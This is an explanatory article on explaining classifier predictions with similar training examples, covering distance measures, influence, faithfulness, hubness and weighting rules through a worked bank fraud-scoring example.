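# Explaining a classifier's predictions with similar training examples

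## What it means to explain a prediction with similar past cases

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as payments into fraudulent and legitimate, or tumours into malignant and benign. Most classifiers learn from past cases whose class people already know, and many give an answer without a reason. One way to supply something like a reason is to find the past cases that most resemble the new one and show them to whoever has to act on the answer. Researchers call this example-based or case-based explanation.

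A hypothetical bank uses a classifier to give every card payment a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means fraud is more likely. Payments with high scores go to an analyst. One payment scores 0.82. Beside the score, the analyst's screen lists five earlier payments, each with its distance from the new one and the label investigators eventually gave it.

| Neighbour | Distance from the new payment | Label |
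|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | fraud |
| B | 0.4 | legitimate |
| C | 0.5 | fraud |
| D | 0.8 | legitimate |
| E | 1.0 | legitimate |

The closest match was fraud, which fits the score, but three of the five payments were legitimate, which fits it rather poorly. Whether the analyst should worry about the mismatch depends on what the five payments are meant to show, and the analyst can't tell that from a screen like this one.

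### The basic terms

The new payment is the query case. The classifier's training examples are the past payments it learned from, each recorded with its amount, merchant, country, time of day and a label. The five payments on the screen come from a case base, the set of labelled examples that the software searches. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts et al., 2019) describes a display of this kind designed for real fraud analysts, with a case base limited to cases whose true class was already on record when the model was trained. A case base can be the training set, but the bank might prefer to search last month's payments, which the classifier has never seen.

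A distance is a number that gets smaller the more alike two cases are. Someone has to choose how to compute it, and a common choice is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two records' fields. The same formula works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent cases internally. Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the list from a chosen layer can serve as the embedding.

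A k-nearest-neighbour classifier uses a case base and a distance, and needs no further training. It finds the k stored examples closest to the query case and predicts the most common label among them. For the payment above, k = 1 gives fraud, k = 3 gives fraud by two to one, and k = 5 gives legitimate by three to two. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, describe the trade-off in choosing k. A small k lets one odd label decide the prediction, while a large k includes cases too distant to resemble the query much.

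A similarity weight makes the cut-off less abrupt. It is a non-negative number that grows as an example gets closer to the query case, usually scaled so that all the weights sum to one. The weighted vote for fraud is then A and C's combined share of the total weight. Several formulas turn distances into weights, and the choice of formula can change whether A and C outweigh the other three.

This arithmetic doesn't have to involve the classifier that produced the 0.82, which may be a neural network that never compares the payment with past cases.

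### Three claims in one list

The most modest way to read the list is as a claim about outcomes, that two in five payments like this one have turned out to be fraud. This outcome claim needs correct labels and a distance under which close cases tend to share an outcome. The bank can test the distance by finding the neighbours of old payments with known outcomes and checking whether payments with a higher share of fraudulent neighbours were fraudulent more often. The claim also needs more than five cases. If the five were a random draw from all payments of this kind, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate among such payments would run from about 5% to 85%. The case base must also contain fraud in roughly its natural proportion. If the bank makes half the cases fraud so that the rare class is well represented, fraudulent neighbours will turn up far more often than the real fraud rate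 justifies.

The classifier does not appear in that paragraph, and the outcome claim would be just as true or false if the bank had no classifier.

A more ambitious reading is that the classifier itself places these five payments close to the new one. This representation claim needs a distance measured inside the model. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, repeats the point that a distance between raw inputs analyses the data and reveals little about how the model works. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to be interpretable. Their report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, sets a strict condition: similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's actual representation, which is guaranteed when the encoder used for retrieval (the part of the model that produces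 the embedding) also feeds the prediction.

Two cases that are close together in the classifier's embedding can still get different scores, because later layers can separate them. It is therefore worth looking up the scores that the classifier gives to the neighbours. The analyst's screen shows only the neighbours' labels, which are evidence about outcomes rather than about the classifier.

Suppose the classifier scores neighbour B at 0.79, but investigators cleared it. B's outcome counts against fraud, but B is still a good example of what the classifier treats as the same kind of payment. It is also a useful warning that the classifier has a history of false alarms on similar payments. Users tend to confuse a neighbour's actual outcome with the classifier's prediction for it. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) model their explanations on the way appraisers value a house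 from the sales of similar houses. They observe that someone shown a similar case will expect the new case to have a similar prediction "or even" a similar actual value. They note that one can average either quantity over the neighbours, though the two averages will differ for a classifier that makes mistakes.

The causal claim is that these five payments made the classifier output 0.82. The technical term is influence, which means how much a prediction would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight in training. Measuring influence directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires deleting A from the training set, retraining the classifier, scoring the payment again and comparing the two scores, then doing the same for B. Researchers mostly estimate the change instead, but the distance between two payments is not an estimate of it. Madsen and colleagues, whose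 system retrieves training text that resembles the model's output, say explicitly that they do not claim influence, because that would require approximating the results of retraining. If the bank's case base consists of last month's payments, which were never in the training set, the causal claim is false because those payments cannot have shaped the classifier.

The field's terms make these claims easy to confuse. Madsen and colleagues call their retrieval of similar text "training data attribution", which suggests causation, although they go on to reject the causal reading. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) uses "example-based explanation" to mean sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 training examples chosen from a ranking by estimated influence. Poché and colleagues treat "similar examples" and "influential instances" as two separate families of method, which is safer.

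### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

How much a list of neighbours reveals about a prediction depends on how the classifier works. If the bank's classifier were a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier, the weights on the screen could be the ones it used to calculate the prediction, which would make them a built-in explanation. (It could not be a classifier that weights these five payments equally, because that would give 0.4, not 0.82.) *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes models of this type as keeping a memory of training cases, which serve as the evidence for each prediction.

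A nearest-neighbor classifier often works poorly on raw records, and one remedy is to use a neural network's embeddings instead. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, and froze it. They took each image's embedding from one of the network's 20 convolutional layers and predicted its label by majority vote among the k nearest training images. With k = 10, each of those images has a weight of one tenth, and all other training images have a weight of zero. With a well-chosen layer, this method matched or beat the original network's accuracy on three image datasets.

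The explanation is built in only if the neighbours actually make the prediction. If the bank lets the original network decide and only displays the neighbours, the same list becomes an after-the-fact explanation, produced by a separate procedure for a classifier that does not predict by comparing examples. This is the usual arrangement, and Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that it lets people interpret an opaque model without giving up any predictive performance.

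In *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) objects that neighbours are a sound explanation only when the classifier works by nearest neighbours or something close to it. Otherwise, he argues, the display assumes a structure that the classifier does not have. The explanation can then contradict the prediction, as when the software labels a case A and then reports that 10% of nearby cases are A. In an earlier experiment on predicting reoffending, Dodge and his co-workers explained each prediction with the people whose recorded features were identical to the defendant's. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the label that the explanation was meant to support.

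The bank's payment has a milder form of the same problem, since it scored 0.82 but only two of its five neighbours were frauds. Dodge's objection is strong against a screen that presents the neighbours as the reason for the score, but much weaker against one that presents them as the outcomes of similar past cases. On the second kind of screen, the disagreement between the score and the neighbours is a finding, possibly the most useful thing the analyst will learn about this payment.

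Even when a classifier predicts by comparing inputs with training examples, showing those examples may not fully explain the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that predict from the similarity between an input and stored parts of training images. They found that inputs with different predictions can have the same explanation, so the explanation shown must leave out something that determined the prediction. The design of Dong and colleagues has a different limitation. Only the ten nearest training images vote on the prediction, but the whole training set shaped the embedding that determines which images are nearest.

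### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the classifier reached its prediction, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called it dangerous to conflate the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model may be the worst possible result. They also advised verifying claims of "inherent interpretability" rather than taking them on trust.

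Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a fictional tool that highlights words in a text. When the model is right, the tool highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will make better decisions with this tool because the highlights look sensible when the model is right, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' opinions of an explanation nor users' performance with it can measure faithfulness.

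Neighbours have an advantage in plausibility because they are real cases with real outcomes. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, recommended training cases because they make convincing evidence for a prediction. But leaving out some of the neighbours can easily make the evidence more convincing without any change to the classifier. If the bank's screen left out B, D and E, the analyst would see two frauds and a high score.

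As of 2026, there is no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes this as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary by task and model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three established measures for explanations that score or select parts of the input, and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In its analysis, the measures differ in how the explanation is interpreted as a claim about the model, which comparisons are used to test that claim, and how the results are combined.

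Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss neighbours, but their diagnosis also applies to them. We can't judge whether the list of five is faithful until we decide what the list is used to claim. If the claim is about the classifier's representation, testing it requires examining the embedding and the neighbours' scores. If the claim is causal, testing it requires retraining the classifier or having a good estimate of the effect of retraining. If the claim is about outcomes, it is accurate or inaccurate about payments, and faithfulness to the classifier is irrelevant.

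### Where the idea came from

Chen and Shah trace nearest-neighbour classification to the *Book of Optics* by the 11th-century scholar Alhazen. He used it to explain how people recognise what they see, and allowed for an object to be left unclassified if it was too unlike anything known. Fix and Hodges formalised the method in 1951. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, with enough data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable.

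Using neighbours as explanations owes much to case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones. Weerts and colleagues state its premise as "similar problems have similar solutions" and say that decision-support systems built on it became popular in the 1990s. The standard account has four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit the new problem, and retain the result for future use. Explaining another system's prediction mostly uses the retrieval step.

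In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed using cases to explain a model that does not reason from cases. Keane and Kenny (2019) summarise the proposal in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. A neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. For a new patient, the method measured the Euclidean distance between the activations of the network's hidden layer (the numbers it computes between input and output) and those for every training patient, then retrieved the closest. The 1999 paper reported no user trials and no detailed results on how well the method worked.

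Lipton took up the proposal in 2016 under the name "explanation by example". He suggested reporting, alongside the prediction, the other examples that are nearest to the case in the model's hidden activations. That is a representation claim, but his illustration also gives a reason for the prediction. He writes that a tumour is classified as malignant "because to the model it looks a lot like these ...". The search for neighbours shows that the model represents the tumours similarly, but it doesn't show that this similarity is why the model classified the tumour as malignant.

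Reviews often credit Caruana's group alone, which Keane and Kenny consider unfair to a South Korean group that paired neural networks with case-based systems at about the same time. That group, which included Shin and Park, weighted the input fields instead of using the hidden layer. One of their methods set a field to zero, recorded how much the network's output changed, and averaged the change over the training set. Fields that changed the output more got more weight in the distance calculation. Both groups used the trained network to measure similarity, but their methods can retrieve different neighbours for the same query case.

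## Choosing the measure of similarity

Someone at the bank chose the formula that produced the distances on the analyst's screen, 0.2 for payment A and 0.4 for payment B. A different formula would give different distances and probably different payments. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features and distance can make nearest-neighbour prediction impossible. It can also ruin an explanation. The main options differ in whether they use the classifier to calculate distance. If they don't, the neighbours can support a claim about outcomes but not about the classifier.

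| What the measure compares | Does it depend on the classifier? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw field values | No | Almost none |
| Field values, weighted by overall importance | Only through the field weights | One importance calculation per version of the classifier |
| Field values, weighted by importance for the query case | Only through the field weights | Extra predictions for every query |
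| Lists of field contributions (SHAP values) | Yes | A SHAP calculation for the query and every stored case |
| Embeddings from a hidden layer | Yes | One pass through the network per case, plus storage |
| Shared leaves in a random forest | Yes, but it works only for forests | One pass through the trees per case |
| Loss gradients | Yes | One number per model parameter for every case |

### Comparing the records

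The simplest measures compare two records field by field. For records a and b with m numerical fields, the weighted Euclidean distance is

d(a, b) = √( w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + … + wₘ(aₘ − bₘ)² )

where each w is the weight of a field. With every weight set to 1, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. The bank could replace its classifier with a coin toss and the analyst would still see the same five payments.

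*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* gives an example of the trouble with straight-line distance. Suppose the classifier is a decision tree that first splits on whether the amount exceeds $10,000. A payment of $9,990 and an otherwise identical payment of $10,010 are very close by straight-line distance, but they go down different branches, and the tree may score them by quite different criteria.

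One repair is to give more weight to the fields that matter to the classifier. A common way to measure how much each field contributes to a score is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). It borrows from cooperative game theory a method for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the fields, and the payout is the difference between this payment's score and the average score. Suppose the average is 0.10 and the record has only two fields, amount and country. Knowing the amount alone would move the expected score to 0.30, knowing the country alone would move it to 0.40, and knowing both gives 0.82. The amount therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.42 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average of those, 0.31. The country's value is likewise 0.41, and the two values add up to the difference of 0.72. A record with 50 fields has far too many orders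 to try, so software usually has to estimate the values or exploit the model's structure.

Averaging the size of a field's SHAP values over all the training examples gives an overall weight, which is the same for every query. Using the query case's own SHAP values gives case-specific weights. The two kinds of weight can differ a lot, since the country might matter little for most payments but account for more than half of this one's gap. Nugent and Cunningham instead obtained case-specific weights by altering the query case one field at a time, having the model predict an outcome for each altered copy, and fitting a linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the query counting most. They used the size of each field's coefficient as its weight.

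The software can also ignore the field values and measure the distance between two payments' lists of SHAP values. Because SHAP values add up to the score, payments with nearly the same list must have nearly the same score. Payments with nearly identical records can have different scores, as with the $10,000 rule. In simulated trials on four datasets, this distance did best on three. But the records themselves may look nothing alike. For example, the amount can contribute equally to the scores of a $15,000 payment and a $90,000 payment, and an analyst may not understand why the screen pairs them.

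### Comparing what the classifier computes

In a neural network, the usual choice is to compare embeddings. If h(a) is the embedding of case a, the software can use the Euclidean distance between h(a) and h(b), or their cosine similarity:

cos(h(a), h(b)) = h(a)·h(b) / (‖h(a)‖ ‖h(b)‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths makes the result depend only on their directions, so the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The bank can compute the embeddings of its stored payments once for each version of the classifier. Chen and Shah describe approximate search methods that find close matches quickly even in very large collections.

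A random forest has its own similarity measure, even though it has no hidden layer. The forest consists of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the training examples. Each tree sorts a case into one of its final groups, or leaves. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the similarity of two cases as the proportion of trees in which they land in the same leaf.

Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, showed that this definition misrepresents the forest. Trees usually keep splitting until each leaf contains a single class, so two examples of different classes that both helped to build a tree cannot share a leaf in it. Counting such trees exaggerates the gap between the classes. The corrected measure uses only the trees that did not train on case i, and counts example j only where the tree did train on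 it:

p(i, j) = the average, over those trees, of 1/n if j is in i's leaf and 0 if it is not

Here n is the number of training examples in the leaf. Every tree qualifies when case i is a new payment. Suppose a forest has three trees, and payment A shares a leaf with the new payment in two of them. Those two leaves contain four and two training examples. Breiman's similarity is 2/3, and the corrected similarity is (1/4 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.25.

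The corrected similarities sum to one over the training set, and a weighted vote that uses them reproduces the forest's prediction, except when a tie is broken at random. On held-out test cases, the weighted vote had the same error rate as the forest on 18 of 19 datasets. With Breiman's definition, the two error rates differed by as much as 11.5 percentage points. *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) adds that no other nearest-neighbour weights recover the forest's predictions exactly. A bank that uses a random forest can therefore get explanations from the forest itself without changing its classifier, although the weight may be spread over far more than five payments.

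Gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between two examples' loss gradients. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An example's loss gradient lists how quickly its loss changes as each parameter changes. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a small training step that lowers the loss on one will also lower it on the other. The query case has no known label yet, so its predicted label takes the place of the true one.

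Influence functions use the same gradients to estimate how much a training example affects the query's loss. The formula is g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example), where g is the loss gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Researchers often test this estimate alongside measures of similarity.

Comparing gradients can take a lot of time or memory. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) timed a measure closely related to gradient cosine. It took about nine minutes to explain one prediction of a small network for handwritten digits, and more than an hour and a half for one prediction of ResNet-18. Compressing the gradients by random projection cut the time for ResNet-18 to 0.016 seconds, but required 18 minutes of preparation and about 5.5 gigabytes of memory. Methods that use only the last hidden layer took 0.003 seconds and used 21 megabytes.

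### Testing the measures

The most thorough comparison is *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* by Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020). They tested 14 measures on six datasets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and neural networks as the classifiers. They trained each model ten times and drew 500 test cases each time.

The model randomization test checks whether a measure of similarity depends on the classifier at all. It ranks the training examples by similarity to a test case, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose parameters are random. If the two rankings agree closely, training has made little difference to the explanation, and the measure fails the test.

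The identical class test checks whether the most similar training example has the label that the model predicted for the test case. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two and trained a model to distinguish only the merged classes. They then checked whether the most similar training example came from the same original class as the test case. For example, if cats and trucks are merged into one class, a picture of a cat should still retrieve a cat.

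| Measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fields, Euclidean | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
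| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine based on the scores, which are average success rates. They traced the poor results of the dot products and influence functions to a few training examples with unusually long vectors. A long vector has a large dot product with almost any vector that points even slightly in its direction, so the same odd images were selected as similar to test cases of every class. Cosine avoids this problem by dividing out the vectors' lengths.

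The averages make gradient cosine look slightly too good on the subclass test because they include logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and therefore no hidden-layer scores. On the seven neural networks alone, gradient cosine averages 0.72, while the cosine over all hidden layers averages 0.74. Most of these networks were tiny, with fewer than 30,000 parameters. On the one larger model, MobileNetV2, the last-layer cosine found an example of the predicted class every time.

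That same model shows that the last layer can lose distinctions within a class. After Hanawa and colleagues retrained it on the two merged classes, its last-layer cosine similarity found the right original class only 32% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for picking at random within the correct merged class. A network that has learned only to separate fraud from legitimate payments may likewise place stolen-card fraud close to fake-merchant fraud in its last layer. Earlier layers may keep the distinction, but the measure that used all the layers failed the randomization test, because on handwritten digits its rankings for trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78. The test was lenient, since the last-layer measures passed despite correlations of about 0.6 on one dataset.

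### Why a pass proves little

Hanawa and colleagues call their tests minimal requirements and say that a measure that fails one should not be used. However, a poor measure can still pass the randomization test, because the test only checks that the classifier affects the ranking, and a measure could respond to the classifier's parameters in a meaningless way.

Both class tests measure plausibility, as Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that someone told that an image is a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog will conclude that the model is making errors, and may start to ignore it even when it is correct. That may well be true, but the closest case in the classifier's embedding sometimes has the other label, and the analyst ought to know when it does. A measure could score 100% on the identical class test by searching only the examples with the predicted label.

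Gradient cosine does something similar. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are the residuals (the predicted probabilities minus the labels). With two classes, the first factor is +1 when the stored label matches the predicted label and −1 when it does not. The sign changes in the same way for any two-class network trained with the usual loss, with gradients of the network's output replacing x and x′.

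This would be a serious problem for the bank. The classifier labels the new payment fraud, so the measure would reverse the sign of every legitimate payment's similarity. Payment B, which the classifier scored at 0.79 and investigators cleared, would probably rank among the least similar payments in the case base. The analyst would see only frauds, regardless of how similar payments had turned out. Gradient cosine can show which examples would have pushed the classifier in the same direction during training, but anyone who wants to know how similar cases turned out needs a measure that doesn't use the stored labels.

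### What later tests added

In 2024, Yolcu and colleagues repeated the class and subclass tests on two image datasets and added two new tests. In one, they gave some training images wrong labels, ranked the training set by total relevance to the test predictions, and measured how early the mislabelled images appeared. In the other, they made the same change to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the change with that class. They then made this change to test images of other classes, kept the ones that the network now misclassified, and checked whether the top-ranked training example for each was one of the altered images.

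On handwritten digits, gradient similarity and influence functions did well on different tests. Gradient similarity scored 0.979 and 0.975 on the class and subclass tests and found an altered image 97.7% of the time, but it scored 0.030 on mislabelled images, where a random ranking would get 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.107 and 0.096 on those two tests and never found an altered image, but they scored 0.991 on mislabelled images. Influence functions tend to favour examples with a high loss, and mislabelled examples usually have a high loss. The pattern was weaker on colour photographs, where influence functions scored 0.835 on the class test.

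A single ranking of measures from best to worst is therefore not much use. A bank that wants to correct errors in its labels should use a different measure than a bank that wants to know whether its classifier relies on some quirk of the data.

More direct tests of similarity are circular. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) scores relevance as the average similarity between the query case and the examples in its explanation. That score requires a similarity function suited to the domain, so someone has to decide what counts as similar before running the test.

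### How distances mislead

The units of the fields can affect which payment is nearest. For example, a bank might compare a payment of €120 at 3 a.m. with two stored payments, one of €160 at 3 a.m. and one of €125 at 3 p.m. With amounts in euros and times in hours, the distances are 40 and 13, so the afternoon payment is closer. If the bank first divides each field by its standard deviation, say €200 and 6 hours, the distances become 0.2 and 2.0, and the night-time payment is closer. Rescaling like this is standard practice, but it is also a choice to give one standard deviation of amount the same weight as one of time.

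Irrelevant fields make a similarity measure less accurate because each one adds its own differences to the total. The size of this effect depends heavily on the data. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the Euclidean distance between raw pixels found an image of the right class 93% of the time for handwritten digits, which sit on a plain background, but only 26% of the time for colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Weighting the fields by importance helps if the importance scores are right.

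Distances between points also vary less, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. Two points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 3 dimensions are about 2.3 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. In 300 dimensions the average is about 24.5, but the standard deviation is still only about 1, so almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that each point still has a nearest neighbour, but that a little noise is likely to change which one it is.

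Another consequence is that a few examples, called hubs, become neighbours of very many cases. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) credits Radovanović and colleagues with describing hubs in 2010. A point slightly closer than most to the average of the data will be slightly closer to nearly everything, and when all distances are almost equal, that is enough to make it a neighbour of many cases. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that hubs can turn up in the results of many unrelated queries.

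Hubs are common in real embeddings. *GICDM* (2026) counted how often each image appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other images. The least affected case was ImageNet photographs embedded with the image model DINOv2. Even there, the top 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% never appeared. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear.

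If one of the bank's old frauds became a hub, it would appear beside many payments that have little to do with it and make each of them look slightly more suspicious. The bank can check for this by running a month of alerts through the search and counting how often each stored payment appears. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) discusses centring as one remedy. In its simplest form, centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. This changes the cosines but not the Euclidean distances, so it can help only if the bank uses cosine similarity. Stronger corrections adjust the similarities directly, so the list no longer shows which payments are closest in the classifier's own embedding space.

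### When the analyst and the classifier disagree about similarity

Even a measure that avoids all these problems can retrieve examples that look irrelevant to a reader. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the training examples that several methods retrieve for language models. Keyword search found examples that shared words with the test case. Comparing the model's hidden representations sometimes found examples of loosely the same type of task, and sometimes examples with no obvious relation to the test case. In one instance, the retrieved texts seemed unrelated in meaning, but two had answers that gave dates, as the test case did. Perhaps the model represents the form of an answer more strongly than its topic. These are interpretations of individual cases, so they can't show how often retrieved examples look irrelevant.

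Nugent and Cunningham noted in 2005 that a similarity measure can contain a lot of knowledge about its domain, and that a novice who lacks that knowledge may not see why a retrieved case is relevant.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to train the disagreement away. They showed people a reference image and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. They then trained an image classifier on two goals at once:

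total loss = λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × triplet loss

The triplet loss for each judgement is max(d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0), where d is distance in the embedding, r is the reference, p is the candidate that the person chose and n is the other candidate. The loss is zero when p is at least 1 closer to r than n is. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight. They collected 4,000 judgements for 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 for chest X-rays.

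To test the result, they asked other people to classify images with the help of the nearest training example from each class, without showing them the model's prediction. These were the participants' accuracies:

| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Normal or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Network trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
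| Random choice within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The result in the middle row is alarming. The classifiers trained on labels alone were about 97% accurate, but on the butterfly task their nearest neighbours helped people less than random examples did. A classifier can evidently be very accurate and still have a measure of similarity that doesn't help the people it is supposed to assist.

The reason the human judgements helped so much is less clear. When people compared the two networks' examples from the predicted class, they preferred those from the network trained on human judgements only 53% of the time for butterflies and 52% for X-rays, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gain may have come mostly from the example of the other class. In experiments with a simulated person and drawings of fictional insects, the advantage was usually larger for examples of the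 other class.

The simulations also show that training on an analyst's similarity judgements helps only if the analyst considers at least some of the relevant features. Head and body size determined the insects' species, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. When the simulated person judged similarity by the irrelevant features alone, the new method was 75.9% accurate, compared with 75.3% for ordinary training. When the person weighed all four features equally, the accuracies were 100% and 92.9%.

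The participants were laypeople who worked with images, while fraud analysts compare tables of fields, so the benefit may differ in size for analysts. The method also requires the bank to train and deploy a new classifier, because the neighbours don't explain the old one's predictions.

It would take less work to keep the old classifier and search for neighbours in a separate embedding trained only on analysts' judgements. Liu and colleagues warn against presenting such neighbours as a justification for the prediction. They call this persuasion, because the examples would look convincing but come from a different model from the one that made the prediction. The bank could still show them, with their outcomes, as past cases that its analysts would consider comparable, as long as the screen did not present them as the reason for the prediction of 0.82.

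## Turning distances into weights and checking them against the classifier

After choosing a distance measure, the bank has to decide how much more payment A, at a distance of 0.2, should count than payment E, at 1.0. If all five neighbours count equally, the fraud share is 0.40. Two common formulas that give closer neighbours more weight raise the share to 0.60 and 0.70, compared with the classifier's score of 0.82. The choice of formula, which the analyst never sees, can therefore determine whether the neighbours seem to support the alert or contradict it.

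### Weighting rules

The inverse-distance rule gives neighbour i a raw weight of

uᵢ = 1 / dᵢ

where dᵢ is its distance from the query case. Payments A to E get raw weights of 5, 2.5, 2, 1.25 and 1. An exact duplicate of the query would get an infinite weight, so software usually adds a small constant to every distance.

The Gaussian rule is

uᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²)

where s is the width, in the same units as the distance. A neighbour at distance zero gets a raw weight of 1, a neighbour at distance s gets 0.61, and a neighbour at three times s gets 0.01. A small width means that only very close cases count.

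With either rule, dividing each raw weight by the total makes the weights sum to one:

wᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + uₖ)

With inverse-distance weights, the vote for fraud from A and C is (5 + 2) / 11.75, or 0.60. The table rounds the weights to two places.

| Rule | A (fraud) | B | C (fraud) | D | E | Vote for fraud | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
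| Inverse distance | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 3.7 |
| Gaussian, width 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Gaussian, width 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 4.9 |

The last column is the effective number of examples:

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

The effective number of examples equals k when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when one example has all the weight. At width 0.3 the screen lists five payments, but the vote is about as precise as an average over 2.6 equally weighted ones. The vote's standard error is roughly 0.29, so a vote of 0.70 from these payments is hardly distinguishable from a vote of 0.40.

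Neural-network designs often use an exponential rule instead. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) uses exp(−d/τ), where τ, the temperature, does the same job as the width. With cosine similarity, the rule becomes exp(similarity/τ). *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) sets τ to 0.07, so a neighbour whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times its weight.

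Wang and Sabuncu also give an exact formula for what happens to the vote when one example drops out. If example j has weight wⱼ, then

new vote = (old vote − wⱼ × yⱼ) / (1 − wⱼ)

where yⱼ is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. At width 0.3, dropping A takes the vote from 0.70 to 0.36, and dropping B takes it to 0.97. A vote that one old payment can move that far is weak evidence. The formula describes the vote only, and has no bearing on how the classifier would have scored the payment if it had never trained on A.

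Scaling the weights to sum to one also hides how close the neighbours are overall. Suppose the five distances were 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, so that nothing in the case base was close to the new payment. The scaled inverse-distance weights would be the same as before, and so would the vote of 0.60. The Gaussian rule with width 0.3 does worse. It would give A almost all the weight and produce a vote of 1.00, which would look like unanimous support for a payment unlike anything on file. The bank should keep the raw distances, or the total of the raw weights, and show one of them beside the vote.

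### Choosing k and the width

The bank can choose k and the width by trying several values on held-out payments, which are old payments with known outcomes that are not in the case base. For each held-out payment, the software finds the neighbours and computes the weighted vote at each setting. It then scores the votes against the outcomes, for example with the log loss, which is −ln(vote for fraud) if the payment was fraud and −ln(1 − vote for fraud) if it was legitimate. The bank picks the setting with the lowest average loss.

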